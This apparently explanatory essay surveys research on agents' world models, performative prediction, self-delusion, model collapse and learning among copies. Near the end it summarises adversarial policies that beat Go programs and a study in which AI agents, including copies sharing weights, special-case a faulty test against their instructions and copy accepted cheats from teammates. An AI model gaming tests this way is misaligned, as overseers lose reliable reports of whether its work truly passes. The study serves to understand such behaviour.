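The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent has to press it 100 times. Before starting, the agent must choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If k is 50, a competent agent chooses the second goal, and if k is 90, it chooses the first. It switches when k is near 70, which reveals its estimate of the probability without anyone inspecting its internals.

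With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 subgoals and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound for 101 subgoals is about 0.005, five times the probability, so an agent can be competent by this standard while knowing almost nothing about some rare outcomes. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action don't need a model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

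They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem measures success against the best possible policy, not the best in the agent's class. An agent that is only guaranteed to do well relative to its class may therefore have a poor model, if every policy in the class is poor. But an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals must have an approximately accurate model of the relevant transitions. Non-realizability limits competence but doesn't rule it out, since the model only has to be accurate enough for the goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can be guaranteed to perform close to the best possible policy on long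 tasks in domains that it can't feasibly learn to model, and that some learning during use will be necessary in those domains.

The required model has to predict what follows each action, but it need not represent which of several things that change together causes the others. The network that forecast orbits, for example, did so without learning gravity. The theorem also applies only to agents that succeed at some odd goals, such as making a door open no more than 70 times. A coding agent might do its normal work well and fail at these.

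Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe, and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate δ must be below 1/2. An agent that picks between the two bets by flipping a coin already has at least half the best possible chance of success, and we can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

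The assumption that transition probabilities never change is harder to justify for an agent working in a company, where colleagues edit the same files and may adapt to what they expect the agent to do. Such an agent also can't always return to an earlier state, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

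## Agents whose outputs change what they predict

When colleagues adapt to an agent, its environment comes to depend on what it does, and sometimes on what it predicts. In an extreme example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

Suppose the road can pass north or south of a lake, and the builders always choose the side that the published map doesn't show. The mapmaker may know exactly how the builders will react, so the mapmaker's hypothesis class can include the true process, and even give it probability one. Any published map will still be wrong, though an unpublished one could be accurate. A larger hypothesis class can't solve this problem, because the published map helps determine the route.

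### Retraining on a target that moves

Most forecasts have milder effects. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Each model θ therefore has its own data distribution D(θ), the one that arises when people use that model. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals:

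- A model is stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data it produces. Retraining on those data then gives the same model again.
- A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that it would itself produce.

They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough, and

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1.

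Suppose a traffic app forecasts how many more cars than usual will cross a bridge. If it forecasts θ, the average number is m + εθ, and retraining on the latest data makes that average the next forecast. The forecast is correct when θ = m + εθ, which gives

θ = m/(1 − ε).

Suppose m is 300 and ε is −2, so each extra car in the forecast keeps two cars away. If the first forecast is 0, the next four are 300, −300, 900 and −1,500, and the swings keep growing, although a forecast of 100 would have been correct.

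Retraining on all past data stops these swings. The first two forecasts are again 0 and 300, which lead to outcomes of 300 and −300. The third forecast is the average of those outcomes, 0, which leads to an outcome of 300. The three outcomes average 100, so the fourth forecast is 100, which is correct, as is every later forecast.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proposes adding a penalty on large forecasts to the squared error. The last column of the table uses a penalty of twice the square of the forecast.

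| ε | Correct forecast | Retraining on the latest data | Retraining on all past data | Latest data, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 | Settles at 600 | Settles at 600, slowly | Settles at 120 |
| −0.5 | 200 | Settles at 200 | Settles at 200 | Settles at 86 |
| −2 | 100 | Swings ever more widely | Reaches 100 | Settles at 60 |
| 2 | −300 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Settles at 300 |

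The learner can represent every number, so the correct forecast is always in its class. Whether it finds that forecast depends on how the drivers respond and how it retrains. With the penalty, the forecasts in every row converge, but to the wrong number. Hardt argues that the ranking can still be correct. If a video site's forecasts influence all videos to the same degree, for example, the penalised forecasts still put the best videos first.

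Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. When ε is −2, the forecast first rises by 300 and then falls by 600. The ratio of the second change to the first is ε, so a learner that knew the formula could then forecast 100 immediately. This assumes that the response is linear and stays the same over time.

A correct forecast doesn't always have the lowest loss. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in, an event has a probability of 0.7 if the forecast is 0.5, and the probability rises by 0.02 for every 0.1 added to the forecast. A forecast of 0.75 is then exactly right and has an expected squared error of 0.188. A forecast of 0.83 raises the event's probability only to 0.77, but its expected squared error is 0.183. The exaggerated forecast has a lower expected error because it makes the event more predictable. Retraining finds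 the correct forecast because it treats the data as fixed, whereas a system that learned from the losses its own forecasts caused would learn to exaggerate.

### When no single forecast is right

Outcomes can also respond abruptly to predictions. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin that students just below the cutoff graduate at a higher rate than those just above it.

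Perdomo and colleagues describe an extreme case, an event that happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 1/2. Every fixed forecast is off by at least 1/2, and repeatedly retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A forecaster who announces 0.49 or 0.51 at random does better on average. The event happens after every 0.49 and never after a 0.51, so it happens about half the time, as forecast. Each forecast is still off by about 1/2, as anyone who checked the 0.49s and 0.51s separately would notice. Randomising helps more if the outcome can't depend on which forecast is drawn. If the road builders had to choose a route knowing only that the mapmaker would toss a coin, the map would be right half the time.

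Farina and Perdomo prove that randomising can always achieve stability, however the world responds. If an agent chooses at random among the models that a low-regret learner has used so far, then on average no single model would have had a much lower loss on the data those models produced. Without randomisation, a stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

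This extends the best-in-class guarantee to outcomes that depend on the forecasts, but it scores each competitor on the data that the learner's forecasts produced, not the data that the competitor's own forecasts would have produced. Suppose an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always announces 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, and no fixed forecast does better on the resulting data. But these forecasts predict the outcomes no better than a coin toss, whereas a forecaster who always announced 1 would have been right every time.

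The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that calibrated forecasts still exist, but did not show how to find them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives efficient methods for finding them however people respond, provided the forecaster may randomise. He also proves that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

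### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent's outputs can mislead it even if nobody reacts to them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows which box has the prize, but the recordings don't show what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

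Now the model acts in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 1/2. More recordings or a larger network wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly.

The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. If an agent chooses a box without knowing where the prize is, it learns about the prize's location only from what it finds inside, not from having chosen that box.

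Ortega and colleagues compared the two ways of updating on a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that updates on its own choice as if the expert had made it multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 6. If the arm then fails to pay out, the odds fall by a factor of 3, which still leaves them twice as high as they were before the choice.

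In two of three runs, this model mostly chose a bad arm, and in one of them it chose the same bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was usually choosing the best arm by the end of each run.

A language model runs the same risk because its context mixes its own words with other people's. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may later treat that guess as evidence about the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible if the model's observations reveal what the expert knew. A coding agent that can read every file and run the tests has less reason to rely on its earlier guesses.

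One way to train an agent to avoid self-delusion is to let it act while an expert reports what the expert would have done at each step. Recordings of the expert aren't enough, because they don't show what would have followed if the expert had chosen as the agent did. DAgger also asks an expert for corrections, but it becomes less useful as the agent gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion can persist even if those predictions are perfect.

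Reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts can correct much of the error without an expert. An agent that opens the boxes itself finds a frog half the time. Since it never knew where the prize was, its recorded choices carry no hidden information. But this corrects the error only on the kinds of task the agent practises.

Developers can also reintroduce the error by training the model to predict only the successful attempts, because in those attempts the opened box always contains the prize. Ortega and colleagues describe a similar mistake in systems that assume a desired result and then predict the actions that led to it.

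### Environments that respond to a policy

Suppose a self-driving car drives cautiously on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so the experiment may show that caution is better. But once they know that such cars are always cautious, they may cut in front of them more often. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study policy-dependent environments like this one, where results depend on how the agent tends to act as well as on what it does. (The earlier bets against Omega are another example.)

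Their version of Newcomb's problem has two boxes, and the agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The transparent box contains 5. A predictor knows the agent's policy and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, the probability that the agent takes only that box. Taking the opaque box alone then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. At any given p, taking both is worth 5 more. But the policy as a whole earns an average of

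p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. Always taking both earns only 5.

A value-based learner estimates the reward from each action and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if each action it takes is the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that had settled on one box but still occasionally tried both would earn 15 from taking both, compared with 10 from taking one. It would then start taking both, and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty.

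Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it earned more than average. Here they would also shift toward taking both, since taking both always earns 5 more. Bell and colleagues leave the general analysis of such methods to later work.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death has chosen the same one. Death knows the traveller's policy and chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't settle on this policy, because it never mixes evenly. Learners whose action probabilities change smoothly with their estimates often do settle in simulations if they become less random slowly enough, but Bell and colleagues prove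 that in some environments these learners also fail to settle.

They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's policy, where the penalty for a loss was ten times the reward for a win. Learners rotated through the moves in ever longer cycles, much as the predictions of Laplace's rule swing back and forth on the doubling blocks.

These learners keep one value for each action, so they can represent the right values for any single policy, but not how the values change with the policy. A learner could instead predict the reward from a whole policy. Bell and colleagues think this would avoid the problem in principle, but they don't know how practical it is.

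Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy. When a coding agent edits a file, what happens next depends mostly on the edit. But if reviewers come to trust the agent and check its work less carefully, its rare mistakes may do more harm than they did in training.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models also influence the text that later models learn from. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites estimates from 2025 that 74% of new web pages contain some AI-generated material and that 30 to 40% of the text on the active web is synthetic. If each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, quality can degrade, a problem researchers call model collapse.

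Rare words show how this happens. Suppose a model starts with exact word frequencies, including one word that makes up 1 in 1,000. Each later model learns its frequencies from 1,000 words written by the one before. There is a 37% chance that the first sample doesn't contain the rare word at all, and a model that has never seen a word won't write it. If this goes on, the word will eventually disappear with a probability of 99.9%. (Otherwise it will replace all the others.)

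Now suppose the developers start with 1,000 real words, keep all the old text, and add 1,000 generated words each time. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its sampling errors matter less. The variance of the estimated frequency stays below about 1.64 times its value after the real sample alone.

Research on larger models of the problem is consistent with this. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), model collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, but several studies found that accumulating real data reduces it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse occurs for normal distributions when synthetic data replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

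But keeping all earlier text can also preserve old errors. Hardt analyses an idealised learner that matches its training data exactly, so sampling error plays no part. If 10% of each training set is fresh real text and the latest model wrote the rest, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by 10% per round and falls to a tenth after 22 rounds. If developers instead add the same mixture to a pool and never remove anything, the distance after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1). Reducing it to a tenth would take on the order of ten billion rounds, because the pool is full of text that repeats the first models' errors.

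*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. One reason is that a constant share of flawed text leaves a constant error, which more text of the same mixture can't remove. That error may be small, and it limits progress rather than causing the steady decline that occurs when synthetic text replaces real text.

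Language models have kept improving while the web has filled with their output. This is only weak evidence that the feedback is harmless, since developers filter their training data and people choose which outputs to publish.

Retraining can absorb the feedback if enough fresh text comes from a source the models don't influence, and Hardt's analysis assumes such a source. People who read a lot of model output may start to write like it, and then even text written entirely by people would partly reflect earlier models. A mild influence would only shift the point where retraining settles, as on the bridge when ε is 0.5. Estimates of how much web text is synthetic don't measure how strongly models influence what people write.

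## Agents that meet copies and equally capable peers

A cautious car's software can usually learn the habits of drivers who cut in front of it, even though those drivers are reacting to the car. Prediction is harder when the other party is an equally capable agent, perhaps a copy, because each has to predict an agent that is predicting it. The argument that an agent can't contain an exact model of itself suggests that realizability is unlikely, and among equally capable agents, assuming realizability can lead to a contradiction.

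### Two players who can't both be right

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each plays to win and can predict the other's move with certainty, the first will match the second's move and the second will show the opposite of the first's. No pair of moves satisfies both conditions, so the players can't both have correct models of each other. Demski and Garrabrant, writing for MIRI, find the same contradiction, a form of the liar paradox, in rock-paper-scissors. They note that realizability may be an unrealistic assumption in ordinary machine learning, but it is usually at least a consistent one.

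In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that if players can avoid the contradiction, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The result applies to repeated games in which every player sees all the moves, gives the others' actual strategies a positive prior probability, and plays a best response to their own beliefs. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

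*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small class with this property, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class.

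Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this. A player caught in mutual defection may now suspect that it is facing tit-for-tat. Cooperating would lower its payoff by 1 in this round but, if the suspicion is right, raise it by 1 in every later round. A patient player will therefore cooperate. Neither tit-for-tat nor any of the original strategies would do so here, so the player's best response is no longer in the class. Adding that response changes what the other player should expect, and therefore the other player's best response, which may now be missing from the class too. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* puts it, the class has to be a fixed point of this process.

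John Nachbar proved in 1997 that many natural classes can't be. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result for games like matching pennies. No class can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
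- For every random strategy in the class, some deterministic one always picks moves to which the random one gives at least a certain probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a further obstacle in 2001. A rational player randomises only between moves that it values exactly equally. Suppose matching on heads pays the first player 1.01 and matching on tails pays 1. This player is indifferent only if it thinks the other will show heads with probability exactly 1/2.01. If small random amounts change the payoffs, the chance that learned beliefs exactly equal such a number is zero. The players then never randomise, so either they fail to predict each other or one of them could win by switching moves and doesn't.

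### An oracle that tosses a coin

If each player tries to predict the other's move by running the other's program, the two simulations call each other forever. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids this loop. It answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability above 1/2?", including about programs that consult the oracle themselves.

One such program asks the oracle whether it will probably output 1 and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2. The definition requires a correct answer only when the probability is above or below the threshold, so the oracle may answer randomly at exactly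 1/2.

Leike and colleagues considered the class of all strategies that a program with access to such an oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy and best responses to beliefs about the class itself. A player in matching pennies can query the oracle about which move is worth more, and if they are worth the same, the oracle's random answer determines the move. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class violates its third condition. One strategy in the class goes through a list of all programs and, in round t, does the opposite of what program t would do, so no deterministic strategy in the class can keep imitating it. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the class is countable, which rules out arbitrary changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can make two values exactly equal.

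Wyeth and colleagues completed the 2016 paper's partial solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They showed that Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of any computable repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round eventually show heads about half the time, even though Bayesian theory doesn't require them to randomise. If the players don't know the rules of the game, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee convergence to equilibrium, because fear of permanent harm can stop a Bayesian from exploring. But if they use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1.

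Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell at any stage how close the guesses are. A real machine could therefore approximate such an oracle in principle.

The theorem also assumes that all the players use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify in the real world. They suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. Copies of a neural network share weights, but this doesn't give them consistent answers about their own behaviour. The solution therefore shows that equally capable agents can have true models of each other without contradiction, but it gives little reason to expect that trained networks do.

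### AIXI as part of its own world

Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that models its own actions and observations as a single sequence. This version has no such oracle, so its own behaviour is outside its hypothesis class, and an adversary can choose actions that keep it from learning that its environment repeats those actions.

On such actions, the probability the agent gives to all its observations so far shrinks to zero, so its total log loss on them grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI, which treats its actions as given and predicts only the observations, has a bounded loss in the same environment. Rescaling the probabilities as described earlier fixes this for deterministic rules.

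The missing hypothesis explains this failure, but the agent might never choose such actions itself. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle avoids the problem because its hypotheses are as powerful as it is. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach underappreciated, but note that this agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

### What a copy's choice reveals

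An agent that models its actions and observations together also treats its own actions as evidence, giving more weight to hypotheses that predicted them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* bases a theory of how agents interact on this. Each hypothesis, called a universe, describes the agent's behaviour along with everything else.

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. In every universe it considers possible, both cooperate or both defect. Its choice doesn't cause the other's, but by cooperating it learns that it is in a universe where both cooperate. It expects a reward of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The usual game-theoretic analysis holds the other player's move fixed, so defecting always yields 1 more.

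The agent doesn't have to be certain that it is facing a copy. Let q be the probability that the other player will make the same choice, whatever it is, and suppose that otherwise the two choices are unrelated. With probability q, cooperating is better by 1, and with probability 1 − q, it is worse by 1. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

and the agent cooperates if q is above 1/2.

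An agent that favours short programs has reason to take such similarities into account. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent, two unrelated agents take about 2,000 bits, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000. The paper proves that Solomonoff's prior always links an agent's behaviour to the rest of its universe in this way. Under the prior, a predictor that uses this link never has a higher expected log loss than one that ignores it, though it can do worse in universes where the agents are dissimilar.

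Treating one's own actions as evidence also caused the self-delusion described earlier, where a model opened a box at random and inferred that the prize must be inside. Treating actions as interventions fixes that mistake, but it also removes the reason to cooperate with a copy. The two cases differ in the agent's hypotheses about its own choices. The deluded model had learned only about an expert who knew where the prize was, so it had no hypothesis in which it chose blindly. If an agent's hypothesis class contains its real universe, including how it chooses, its predictions converge to the truth.

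Under that condition, the paper proves that in repeated games these agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Copies can cooperate in such an equilibrium, but they don't always. If two copies each believe their choices are unrelated, both will defect forever, and because neither ever cooperates, neither learns that the other would have cooperated too. The paper meets the condition by constructing a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use that same predictor. This is an existence proof, like the one for reflective oracles. However, the paper also presents its agents as models of today's language-model agents, which predict their own outputs and their observations together.

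### Low regret without a true model

Another response is to stop requiring true models. In a repeated game, a player's regret is what it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round, given the moves the others made, minus what it actually earned. Simple randomised methods weight moves by their past payoffs, much as a Bayesian mixture weights hypotheses, and this keeps regret low whatever the others do. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, one such method has an expected regret of at most about 148 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.015 per round.

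If every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single move. This follows almost immediately, because zero average regret means that no player would have done better on average by playing a single move throughout. In rock-paper-scissors, each player therefore plays each move with a frequency that approaches 1/3.

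Even a badly mistaken learner can get there. Suppose two copies play rock-paper-scissors, and each assumes that the other picks its moves at random with fixed probabilities. Each estimates those probabilities from past frequencies and plays the best response, a method called fictitious play. Both start as if they had seen one rock, and they switch moves only when another is strictly better. They both play paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on, with each run three rounds longer than the last.

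| Rounds | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 135 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 1,395 | 31% | 33% | 35% |
| 14,850 | 33% | 33% | 34% |

The learners' beliefs are wrong in every round. By the end, each gives every move a probability of about 1/3, although the other's next move is fully determined and nearly always repeats its last one (each changes moves only 98 times in the 14,850 rounds). But they tie every round, and the best single move would have gained only 99 points in total, so their regret is less than 0.01 per round. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play approach an equilibrium in every two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

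Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this fails in other games. In a version of his example, a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, and a tie or loss scores 0. If the players start with suitably different beliefs, one wins repeatedly until the other switches to the move that beats the winner's, and they keep trading places this way. Each winning streak lasts about 47% longer than the one before. The share of rock in each player's history swings between about 13% and 59% forever, much as the estimates from Laplace's rule do on the doubling blocks.

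These players still have low regret, meaning that each earns as much as its best single move would have earned, apart from small losses when it switches. Together they earn about 1 point per round, compared with 2/3 at the game's Nash equilibrium, where both play each move at random a third of the time. Low regret therefore doesn't require play to settle down, and cycling isn't always harmful.

Copies that start with the same beliefs do much worse in this game. They always make the same move, so they tie every round and earn nothing. Each move's frequency still approaches 1/3, so any single move would have won about a third of the time against the other's moves. Neither copy has the hypothesis that the other will do exactly what it does. But knowing this wouldn't be enough, because two identical deterministic players would still tie. They also need independent randomness. With it, a low-regret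 method earns each copy at least about 1/3 per round, even without a model of the other.

Low regret is less satisfactory in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a player's regret equals the number of times it has cooperated. Two copies with vanishing regret therefore defect almost every time and earn about 1 per round, when they could have earned 2 by cooperating. Regret compares what a copy earned with what it would have earned by always defecting against the same moves, but the other copy might have moved differently in response to constant defection.

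### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A low-regret guarantee covers only the opponents a learner played while learning. The two rock-paper-scissors learners play the three moves with nearly equal frequency, but another player who knew the rule they follow could predict every move and beat either of them in every round.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs that learned by playing against themselves. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays at a superhuman level, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. Its most effective strategy was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect.

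In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: training on hand-made positions of this kind, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and changing the network's architecture. Some protected against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which won with variants of the same trick.

Further training helped against the known attacks, so the network could represent better play than it had learned. That part of the failure happened because self-play rarely produced such positions, not because of a missing hypothesis. The later attacks are harder to explain. Following a ring of stones all the way round is a step-by-step task, which can be difficult for a network with a fixed number of layers, so a limit on what the network can represent may also have contributed.

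### Cheating among copies

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Most used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the agents in a team were copies with the same weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests, so an honest agent could submit code that failed or report the faulty test.

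Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With this sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

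Seeing a teammate's cheat had a larger effect. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. In one experiment, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% with one, while for gpt-5.6-terra the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

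Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the accepted label as permission, and the teammate's code also shows them how to pass the faulty test. Both seem to matter. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. Most agents still copied the cheat, however, which supports the second.

In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

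Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of warned agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did when the cheat was labelled as accepted.

It is less clear how far the habit carries over to new work. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The habit seems to depend mostly on what is in an agent's context, which would explain why agents with the same weights behave so differently alone and in a team.

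A missing hypothesis does not explain these results well. The agents who expected the system to accept their cheats were right, and they were also able to recognise a cheat. In one experiment, another copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The workers then saw the cheats, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers cheated anyway.
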